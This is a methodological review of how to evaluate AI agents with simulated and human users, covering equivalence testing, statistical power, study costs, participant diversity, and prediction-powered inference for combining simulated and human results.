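The smaller a user study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference between simulated and human results. Researchers sometimes treat a nonsignificant difference as evidence that the two agree, which would reward them for recruiting fewer people.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists, rather than that there is no difference. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to show that the true difference is below the upper margin and above the lower one. At the 5% level, both tests succeed only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins.

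An equivalence test with a margin of $\delta$ standard deviations needs about $17.1/\delta^2$ people per group for 80% power, or $8.56/\delta^2$ people within subjects, if there is truly no difference. That is about 69 people per group for a margin of 0.5 and about 428 for a margin of 0.2. If a simulator gives a success rate of 63.6% and people truly have the same rate, it takes about 200 independent human conversations to show that the human rate is within 10 points of the simulated one, and about 790 to show that it is within 5 points.

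The household helper NOPA was compared with people and with a planner on ten chores, which could have shown agreement to within about one standard deviation at best. To show that a simulator measures the difference between two agents correctly, researchers should apply the equivalence test to that difference rather than to each agent's score.

The same problem affects the claim by Gong and colleagues that the gains from theory-of-mind methods are often too subtle for users to perceive. About 50 people ranked the four GPT-4o versions, three times each. Assuming ranks were otherwise random, the study had 80% power to detect a difference in average rank of 0.42 between two versions if each person's three rankings were independent, or 0.72 if they were identical. It could therefore have missed a difference several times larger than the 0.10 observed between the best version and the unmodified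 model.

Bayesian methods offer another way to accept that two conditions are practically the same. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, had 25 people copy color sequences from memory with the help of a small humanoid robot. In one condition, the robot communicated through speech, sounds and text. In the other, it also used its gaze and the color of its eyes. The analysis produces a probability distribution for the effect size, and the researchers then compare the range of its most credible values, which contains 95% of the probability, with a "region of practical equivalence" from −0.1 to 0.1:

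- If the whole range lies inside the region, they accept that there is no practical difference.
- If it lies completely outside, they conclude that there is a difference.
- If it overlaps the edge, the data are insufficient to decide.

For task time, the range extended past both ends of the region, so the data were inconclusive by their own rule. They nevertheless concluded that communication did not affect task time. Accepting that conclusion would require about 385 people if the scores follow a bell curve, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

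### The debate over retrospective power

Campos and Adorno also calculated the power of their study after it was finished. They drew possible effects from the distribution they had estimated, simulated 1,000 new samples from them, and counted how often the result met their criterion, a credible interval entirely above 0.1. This happened in 41% of the samples for the number of errors on a difficult task, with sequences of eight colors, and in 90.3% for how efficient the interaction felt.

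The 41% is consistent with another of their results, that the effect on errors had a 96.7% probability of being above 0.1. That probability is based on the data from this study, while the 41% is how often another study of the same size would meet a much stricter standard, that almost the entire distribution lies above 0.1.

Campos and Adorno take the 90.3% power as a sign that their result for perceived efficiency is robust despite the small sample. This reasoning is circular because the power calculation uses the effect observed in the same 25 people. If chance inflated that effect, it also inflated the calculated power.

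This is a form of the problem that statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey described for "observed power", which treats the effect found in a study as the true one. Bartlett and colleagues explain that observed power depends directly on the p-value and therefore adds almost nothing to a nonsignificant result. For a simple two-sided test, p = .05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, p = .20 gives 25%, and p = .40 gives 13%. Campos and Adorno's method improves on this by accounting for uncertainty in the effect, but it still relies on the study's own results.

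Bartlett and colleagues see a use for calculating power after a study if the effect size comes from elsewhere, such as earlier research, because readers can then judge whether the study could have detected a plausible effect. Wang and colleagues are more skeptical and consider power calculated from a study's own data impractical for both planning and interpretation. A confidence interval avoids the problem because it directly shows which effects are compatible with the data.

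### Sample sizes and replications in practice

In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) analyzed all the manuscripts published in 2014 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Sample sizes varied with the setting and method, ranging from 1 to 916,000, and the most common was 12. Wang and colleagues mention "at least 12" as a rule of thumb in the field. Twelve participants may well be enough for finding usability problems through interviews, but that is usually too few for comparing two agents.

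Studies of robots are often larger. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covered 84 studies with a median of 36 participants. The average was 60, because a few studies were much larger. Another review, *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020), found an average of 44.7 participants and warned that low power could lead to Type II errors. The next table shows the smallest effect that samples of these sizes can detect with 80% power.

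| Studies | Typical sample | Smallest effect, two equal groups | Smallest effect, within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI 2014 manuscripts | 12 (most common) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Personality and robots | 36 (median) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Personality and healthcare robots | 44.7 (average) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Few researchers report how they chose their sample size. Bartlett and colleagues reviewed papers from two conferences on human-robot interaction, held in 2019 and 2020. Of 68 papers with experiments on people, five reported a power analysis, and only three of those had done it beforehand. Of the five studies in those three papers, four recruited more people than the power analysis required, and the fifth had 49 participants when it needed up to 250.

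Reporting is even rarer at CHI. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 5 of 519 experimental papers used power analysis. They also describe a review of 20 studies on security tools for software developers. None had enough power to detect a small effect, and 11 could not reliably detect even a large one. To help researchers plan, Ortloff and colleagues used a language model to extract statistics from 1,692 CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023, then compiled typical effect sizes in 12 research areas. These figures are more specific than Cohen's labels, but they probably have the same upward bias as other published effects.

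Replications could correct exaggerated results, but researchers have little incentive to run them. Wang and colleagues describe them as rare and undervalued in human-computer interaction. Bartlett and colleagues cite a review that found only 3% of over 1,000 psychology journals stated that they welcomed replications.

Some replications also have too little power to be conclusive. Campos and Adorno tried to replicate trends from earlier research, including the finding that people finished a task faster when a robot used its face and gaze as well as speech. They found no clear difference in time with 26 people and a virtual character, or with 25 people and a robot. With samples this small, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The earlier task also differed in requiring the person and the robot to work together, whereas participants in the newer experiments could ignore the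 agent.

If a study found p = .05 and its estimate of the effect was correct, an exact repeat with the same number of people would have only about a 50% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the repeat would need about twice as many people, and more if the first study overestimated the effect.

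## What human studies cost and whom they leave out

Participants' pay is often a small part of what a human study costs. For the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of the 16 participants a $20 gift card, or $320 in total. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports an Overcooked study in which 25 people from Prolific received $10.33 each for about 40 minutes, or $258 in total. Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to build the interface, apply for ethical approval and, in a robot study, attend every session.

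### A cost estimate for two service agents

Suppose a company wants to know which of two customer service agents works better, and their true success rates are 78% and 64%. If each person has four conversations with one agent, the study needs about 63 people per agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected four τ-bench tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, so the cost estimate below uses 40 minutes, along with the $15.50 hourly rate from *Diverse Conventions*. The exclusion rate, platform fee, staff hours and staff pay are assumptions.

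1. Two agents need 126 people with usable results. If the company has to exclude one person in ten, it must recruit 140.
2. They spend about 93 hours on the study and earn $1,447.
3. A platform fee of one third adds $482.
4. Staff spend 60 hours on the interface, a pilot and checking the data, and 20 hours on the ethics application. At $50 an hour, this costs $4,000.

The total is about $5,900, and participants receive a quarter of it. If the success rates were 66% and 60% instead, the company would have to recruit about 900 people, and pay and fees alone would rise from $1,900 to $12,400.

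Studies can lose much more than one in ten participants. Hauser and colleagues excluded 35 of the 420 people in their online robot study, but *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) kept only 236 of its 366 entrants in the final sample. At that rate, the company would need about 195 recruits.

Pay also varies. Zhang and colleagues paid their Overcooked players an average of $19.46 an hour, while participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), most of whom came in person, received a $10 gift card for about an hour. *AI GameStore* (2026) cites the ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, under which researchers should pay at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country. A laboratory in a rich country therefore can't save much by recruiting in a poor one. Seshadri and colleagues paid the same amount in all four countries in their study.

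### Online games, laboratory robots and disabled participants

The next table applies the same rates to a study in which 34 people, enough to detect a medium effect, each try two agents. The laboratory estimate is based on two staff members working 90 minutes each per session, since Hauser and colleagues needed one researcher to instruct participants and another to operate the robot out of sight. The estimate for disabled participants is based on eight staff hours per person, including recruitment and setup, and $60 for transport. The table does not account for exclusions or the price of the robot.

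| | Online game | Laboratory robot | Robot with disabled participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 40 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Participants' pay | $351 | $527 | $1,054 |
| Platform fee or transport | $117 | $0 | $2,040 |
| Preparation and ethics application | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Staff time for sessions | $0 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Total | $4,468 | $9,627 | $20,694 |
| Total per person | $131 | $283 | $609 |

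The totals depend heavily on the assumed staff hours. But even with half as many session hours, the study with disabled participants would cost about three times as much as the online game.

Simulated games cost almost nothing by comparison. Zhang and colleagues' version of Overcooked runs at about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor during training. Each of their 73 participants played a 200-step game with each of six agents, for a total of 87,600 steps. The simulator could run that many steps in about three seconds, which would cost well under a cent if the processor rents for $2 an hour.

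The physical-care robots that Erickson and colleagues tested in virtual reality had trained on 50,000 simulated trials per policy. If each trial lasted 20 seconds, as in their human study, training one policy with real people would take 278 hours. At the table's rates for pay, transport and session staff, that would cost about $46,000 in the laboratory and $68,000 with disabled participants.

The cost difference is much smaller for chatbots. If a language model can play the customer for 50 cents a conversation, the 504 conversations in the service example cost $252, compared with $1,929 in pay and fees for people. The company's main saving may be time, because it can rerun the simulation overnight whenever it changes the agent.

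### What researchers cut to save money

Researchers can save money by testing fewer agents. In the service example, each extra agent adds 70 recruits and almost $1,000 in pay and fees. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, with about 360 people. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports a compromise in which 130 students each played with the researchers' new Overcooked agent and one of four rival agents, so only about 33 students played with each rival and none played with two.

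Researchers also keep games short. In *Diverse Conventions*, people played each agent for two 40-second rounds in each of two kitchens, so they spent only about 11 of their 40 minutes playing with agents. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, both to reduce randomness and to see whether agents adapted during a game. But each participant played only three games, all in the same kitchen. With shorter games, a study of the same length could have covered more kitchens.

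Laidlaw and colleagues had each participant build the same house in every condition. This keeps differences between houses from affecting the comparison, but it limits the study to 16 houses, each built by one person.

Researchers may revise an agent without repeating the human study, as happened with the Overcooked agents of Carroll and colleagues. Repeating an online study should be relatively cheap because the interface already exists. In the service example, it would cost about $1,900 plus some staff time, but the researchers would need new participants because the original ones have had practice. In a robot study, they would also have to pay for most of the staff time again.

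### Crowd workers and students

Online recruitment reaches a wider range of people than recruitment on a university campus, but the people it reaches still differ from the public. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, participants were 18 to 80 years old and about two thirds were not students. All lived in the United States, 89% reported English as their primary language, and 66% were White. All had signed up to do paid tasks online, so the study probably missed people who find a chat window difficult to use.

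Many cooperative game studies have narrower samples. All 68 participants with valid data in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), another Overcooked study, were between 18 and 31. For *CooT*, Wang and colleagues recruited 27 men and nine women. An agent that suits young people who are used to keyboard games may be too fast for someone older, and these studies could not have detected that.

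Some groups are hard to find. Seshadri and colleagues sought about 40 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over but found only 22. The agent's success rate was lowest with this group, and the small sample makes that rate especially uncertain. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.2, its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 9 for a group of 40.

Their screening also excluded some people, such as Black customers who mix African American Vernacular English with Standard American English. Outside the United States, they could recruit only people aged 18 to 34. In Nigeria, where Prolific has few participants, they used snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others. This tends to produce groups of people who know one another and may be more alike than people in the wider population.

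### Assistive robots tested without their intended users

Nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability the robot is meant for, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024). Among studies that evaluate a technology rather than gather early ideas for it, the share is more than half.

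Nanavati and colleagues give several reasons why people with disabilities are hard to recruit for studies. They tend to have less access to technology, which makes them harder to contact, and barriers to college keep many of them out of the student population that researchers often recruit from. A visit to a laboratory may require a caregiver, a suitable vehicle and changes to meal or medication times. Payment for the session does not compensate for the effort of arranging this.

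Able-bodied participants can't simply replace people with motor impairments. In interviews and home visits for one project, researchers found that most of the people they met could control only one or two directions of movement at a time, while the robot arm could move in seven ways. Someone with full use of both hands would not have this problem unless researchers restricted the controls, and even then would not have the same fatigue or years of practice.

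Reviews of robotics research more broadly also find that disabled people are often missing or unreported. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of diversity in human-robot interaction studies, found that only 39 studies directly reported participants' disability status and that 13 deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or neurodivergent people. Hauser and colleagues likewise accepted only people without visual or hearing difficulties for their online study, so their results do not show how a deaf person would respond to a robot that asks aloud for someone to open the door.

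In *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)*, a 2020 review of 18 studies of healthcare robots, many of the participants aged 65 or over came from rehabilitation or retirement communities, so they may not represent older people who live independently. Ten of the studies did not give participants' country or region, and most of the samples with a known location were European.

Even a study of disabled people can represent only a small part of the group. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) involved 31 disabled students at Cambridge University, 24 of them postgraduates. For *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), 71 people opened an online survey but only 34 gave usable answers, and some of these were relatives or friends of disabled people. After watching a video of the robot, 17 of the 34 said they or the person they cared for would be able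 to use it. Only one person reported that they had used a robotic arm before, so most were probably guessing.

Researchers can reach more people by changing where the study takes place. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) reports that many earlier studies had only one or a few participants with profound motor deficits, and that remote control of the robot allowed more to take part. In the projects that Nanavati and colleagues describe, six people came to a university campus to eat a meal with a feeding robot, ten controlled a robot from home, and 24 tried a robot arm over four days at a rehabilitation trade fair. At the fair, the researchers dealt with noise, poor wireless connections and changing light. They also couldn't reschedule anyone, so they lost participants with every breakdown.

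### Role-play and short exposure

When simulated and human results disagree, the human result is not always closer to what would happen in ordinary use. Participants in the τ-bench studies did not actually have an item to return or a flight to catch. Seshadri and colleagues also told their participants to begin the conversation with a greeting and an email address, and asked them not to invent information. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the chat window showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which a shop's customers would not normally see.

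Both studies may therefore underestimate how much real customers differ from simulated ones. A real customer might start by complaining without giving an email address, or close the chat window after the second question. But real customers also have no script to follow, which could make the agent's task easier, so neither study can show whether the agent would do better or worse with them.

Participants also know that researchers are watching, and may try harder than they would at home. The Overcooked study with 130 students encouraged this by paying participants a 5-yuan bonus for each kitchen where they reached a target score. A bonus helps keep people from giving up on a dull game, but it can also hide how soon they would stop using an annoying assistant.

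Short sessions are another limit. A new robot may hold someone's attention because it is new, and 80 seconds with an Overcooked agent is hardly enough to learn how it behaves. Wang and colleagues had people play eight games in a row with each agent, which still took only about five minutes. Nanavati and colleagues found that long-term partners could tell them what users think after the novelty has worn off. These partners also revealed that the strength of a person's voice can vary from day to day, which affects how well speech controls work. A single visit would probably have missed this.

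### Video, in-person and field results

The door-opening study by Hauser and colleagues allows a comparison of video and in-person results. The online participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well the person in the video represented what they themselves would have done, and the researchers used this rating as a measure of willingness to help.

| | Silent robot | Robot that turned its head and spoke |
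|---|---|---|
| Online: willingness to help (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| In person: opened the door | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Online: perceived social intelligence (1–5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| In person: perceived social intelligence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |

The online video study ranked the two robots correctly on both measures. But online participants rated their willingness to help the silent robot above the middle of the scale, and almost nobody helped it in person. A rating and an action are not directly comparable, but a developer could easily have concluded from the online study that a silent robot would often get help. The difference between the robots in perceived social intelligence fell from 0.68 points online to 0.52 in person, which could be chance with only 26 people. The in-person participants were also much younger, averaging 21 years old compared with 39 online.

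The in-person study also differed from ordinary use. A researcher told participants where to start and which way to walk, and a camera recorded what they did. A passer-by in a hurry might not notice the robot's request. Even some participants missed the head movement and only heard the request. The share of people who would help on a normal day could therefore be well below 11 in 13.

Home use can also reveal goals that researchers would not have thought to test. In one project described by Nanavati and colleagues, a man with motor impairments had a robot in his home for several week-long periods and helped choose its tasks. He wanted to play with his granddaughter, who had barely acknowledged him before, and after three sessions with the robot they had formed a relationship. A standard test of how quickly the robot could fetch a cup would not have measured this. But the result comes from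 one man in one home, and the researchers adapted the system to him.

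## Combining simulated users with small human samples

A developer who can collect only a few hundred human conversations can stage the evaluation, first comparing many agents with simulated users and then testing a few of them with people. For each agent, 157 conversations are enough to tell success rates of 78% and 64% apart. Testing 20 agents with people at that sample size would take 3,140 conversations, but testing only the four that did best in simulation would take 628.

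Based on their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues recommend combining simulated users with a small human sample. People complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks, and the researchers report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same. If several simulators give the same result, it is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but Zhou and colleagues do not consider this a substitute for testing with people. They could not try out the approach in their study because it included only one agent.

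### Choosing the agents and tasks

The simulated first stage can eliminate the agent that would have worked best with people. The revised care robots, for instance, did no better than the originals in simulation but much better with people. A developer who tests only the top-ranked agents with people will never notice such a mistake, so it helps to include one or two from lower in the simulated ranking.

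A simulator can also favor agents that trained with it. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one service agent with a small language model as the user and another with a larger one, then tested both agents with both models. Early in training, each agent outscored the other when tested with the model it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the small model and 8.8 points with the large one. This is weak evidence, because the leads amount to four and nine conversations out of 102 and come from single training runs. Still, it is safer to screen agents with a simulator that none of them trained with.

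If a task set has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, its results should be weighted by how common each kind is in real use. If people succeed at 75% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, the plain average is 55%. But if 80% of real requests are easy, the agent's expected success rate is 67%. The developer should also compare people with fresh simulated runs, to avoid the regression to the mean that affected the results of Seshadri and colleagues.

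*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) used simulated users to prepare an experiment on algorithms that infer a person's writing preferences. The simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made inference easier. In the second stage, with people, the algorithms showed no benefit that justified their extra computation.

If the two stages disagree, the simulated user may have behaved unrealistically or judged the agents differently from real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) repeated a human study in simulation under two conditions that can separate these causes. In the first, a simulated user ranked four models based on a real participant's conversations. In the second, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. If only the first ranking matches the participant's, the disagreement probably comes from the simulated conversations.

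### How many agents it takes to validate a simulator

A simulator that ranks agents at random has a one in six chance of matching the human order with three agents, and a one in 720 chance with six. The last column below shows how many pairs of agents a simulator can put in the wrong order and still do better than chance at the 5% level.

| Agents | Pairs | Chance of matching the whole order | Wrong pairs allowed |
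|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | too few agents |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 in 720 | 2 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 in 40,320 | 6 |

Almost any simulator will rank a useless agent last, so ranking agents better than chance is a low standard. The test should use agents that are about as close in quality as those the developer will later choose between.

With close agents, however, noise in the human scores can hide a true agreement. Suppose six agents have true success rates of 50%, 54%, 58%, 62%, 66% and 70%, and a perfect simulator reports exactly these rates. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

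$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between agents}}{\text{variance between agents} + \text{variance from noise}}}$$

With 50 human conversations per agent, the two variances are almost equal, so the perfect simulator's correlation with the human scores falls from 1 to about 0.7. On average, three of the 15 pairs of agents are in the wrong order, one more than the table's limit. With 200 conversations per agent, the correlation is about 0.9 and only one pair is wrong on average, but the study needs 1,200 conversations.

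Comparing agent rankings from simulated and real users can reveal a fault that other checks miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favor one agent by excusing its errors and accepting flawed work. Three existing sets of simulator measures did not reliably detect this. Comparing the simulator's ranking with one based on real users' reactions did detect it, although Kendall's τ fell by only 0.04. They could detect such a small change because they repeated the comparison on many random samples of sessions. In a single ranking of six agents, swapping one pair changes τ by 0.13. The same language model labeled the reactions of real and simulated users, so its biases could make the two rankings look more alike.

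### Correcting a simulated score with human data

Instead of using simulation only to choose agents, researchers can combine simulated and human results in one estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for correcting the predictions of any machine-learning system with a small set of real measurements. For simulated users, it has four steps:

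1. Run the agent with the simulated user on a large number of tasks, $N$, and average the outcomes.
2. Draw $n$ more tasks at random from the same source and have people do them with the agent.
3. Run the simulated user on those $n$ tasks too, and average the human-minus-simulated differences.
4. Add this average difference to the result of step 1.

If $f$ is the simulated outcome of a task and $Y$ is the human outcome, the estimate is

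$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)$$

where $\tilde{X}_i$ are the tasks with simulated users only and $X_i$ are those with both. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, because the second term measures the simulator's average error.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 75% of 10,000 tasks with a simulated customer. In addition, 100 people do one task each, and the simulated customer does the same 100 tasks. These are invented results:

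| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer succeeds | 52 | 20 |
| Simulated customer fails | 8 | 20 |

On the same 100 tasks, the agent succeeds 60% of the time with people and 72% of the time with the simulated customer. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the 75% average with the simulated customer over all tasks gives a corrected estimate of 63%. This is higher than 60% because the 100 tasks were 3 points harder than average for the simulated customer, and the formula assumes the same was true for people.

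That assumption is too strong here, because people and the simulated customer often failed at different tasks. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, $\lambda$, that controls how much the estimate relies on the simulation. In the example, the estimate becomes $60 + \lambda(75 - 72)$. For any fixed weight, its variance depends mainly on

$$\text{Var}(Y - \lambda f) = \text{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y, f) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)$$

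This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y, f)/\text{Var}(f)$, which is 0.088/0.2016 ≈ 0.44 in the example.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 75.0% | ±0.8 points |
| People alone | 60.0% | ±9.6 points |
| Correction with weight 1 | 63.0% | ±10.1 points |
| Correction with weight 0.44 | 61.3% | ±8.8 points |

Simulation alone gives a very precise but biased estimate of how an agent performs with real users. The unweighted correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the human data alone, a problem that *PPI++* was designed to fix.

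With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance of the combined estimate is $(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the estimate from human data alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and human outcomes. Simulation therefore reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction $\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.40, so 84 people with simulation would give about the same precision as 100 without it. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 25%, and with 0.9 it is 81%.

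### Why the savings are usually small

Statisticians call this use of an easily obtained, correlated measurement a control variate. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tried it on computer-written summaries and answers to questions, with 10,000 human judgments. It reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a larger reduction from the same information.

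In one comparison, automatic scores ranked whole systems much as people did, but their correlation with human judgments of individual answers was only 0.31. A simulator can likewise rank agents well without predicting which conversations will fail, but how much it reduces the need for human testing depends on how well it predicts those failures. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When Llama played the user, the "None" baseline came closest to people's overall success rate of 61%, while the paper's method, CUE, was among the best at reproducing particular kinds of failure.

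Human variability also limits the saving. Let $\rho_m$ be the simulator's correlation with the average result many people would get on each task, and let $\gamma$ be the variance between people on the same task divided by the variance between tasks. Chaganty and colleagues' formula then gives

$$\text{share of participants saved} = \frac{\rho_m^2}{1+\gamma}$$

If tasks have success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, $\gamma$ is 2, and even a perfect prediction of each task's success rate would reduce the number of participants needed by a third. The trained ChatBench simulator had a correlation of 0.63 with people's accuracy on questions answered with GPT-4o, which would reduce the number by about 13% at $\gamma = 2$. An 81% reduction would require either tasks on which nearly everyone gets the same result or a simulator with enough information about each person to predict their individual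 result.

Better predictions can increase the saving. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) combined people's preferences between two chatbot answers with those of an automatic judge. On one dataset, the best untuned judges reduced the number of human judgments needed by 12.2%, and further training raised another judge's saving from 8.3% to 24.8%. That training excluded the tested chatbot's answers each time, so the gain carried over to new chatbots. These judges rated finished answers, whereas a simulated user also has to predict how a conversation will develop.

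Researchers have begun to apply the method to simulated people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) uses it to correct simulated survey answers. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends it to errors that a single weight cannot correct, and also covers simulations that predict only which of two groups will score higher. With such a prediction, a test can assign more than half of its 5% false-alarm rate to the predicted direction. If a study has 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test, assigning 4 of the 5 percentage points to the predicted direction raises its power to 85% if the prediction is right, but lowers it to 68% if the prediction is wrong.

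### Correcting the difference between two agents

A developer choosing between two agents needs to correct the estimated gap between their scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation by replacing each score in the formula with the difference between two systems' scores on the same text. The amount of human annotation saved then depends on how well the automatic differences correlate with the human ones. A simulator that makes both agents look equally good on every task saves none, even if it predicts perfectly which tasks are hard.

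Using the same texts for both systems usually gave more precise results. On six datasets, using different texts raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181% with human scores alone, and by 11% to 167% with the correction.

The method is less reliable with very few people. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test produced too many false positives when the human sample was small, partly because it estimates the weight from the same few scores. They also offer a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap could arise by chance. This test was more reliable but had less power, and it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

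The correction also applies only to the agents that people in the human sample used, and to the kind of people in that sample, so each new agent needs its own human data.

### Retraining the human model on new agents

Developers can also use human data to improve the simulator. They train an agent with the current simulator, record people using the agent, add the recordings to the simulator's training data, and then train the next agent. Repeating these steps gives the simulator examples of how people react to situations that only the newer agents create, such as an agent tearing down a finished wall.

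Old recordings can also mislead the model. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) explains that a label taken from a whole conversation reflects the agent as well as the user. Someone who complained about a bad agent may be labelled "impatient", and the simulator will then complain to a good agent too. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced this fault, agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.06.

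The loop is not guaranteed to improve. If each round replaces the old recordings, the model may no longer capture how people react to earlier agents' mistakes, and a later agent could repeat those mistakes. Returning participants also become more skilled, so the model may end up representing experts even though most real users are beginners.

Testing a simulator on the people used to tune it makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer adjusts a prompt until the simulated success rate equals the 60% measured in 100 human conversations. The apparent error is zero, but a rate measured from 100 conversations typically differs from the true rate by about 4 points. The statistical correction is also too small, because a simulator fitted to the same people has unusually small errors on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require predictions that do not depend on the data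 used to correct them.

The simplest solution is to split the participants into separate groups for tuning and testing. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) waste less data by dividing it into several parts. They train a model on all but one part, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. In their tests, this gave more statistical power than setting aside one fixed group for training.

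When user-study data is split into tuning and test sets, all of a person's conversations should go into the same set, because they are not independent. If the developer wants to use the simulator on new tasks or agents, the test set should also include tasks or agents left out of tuning. Once the developer has used the test results to choose between two versions of the simulator, those participants' conversations have become part of the tuning data, and the next test needs new participants.
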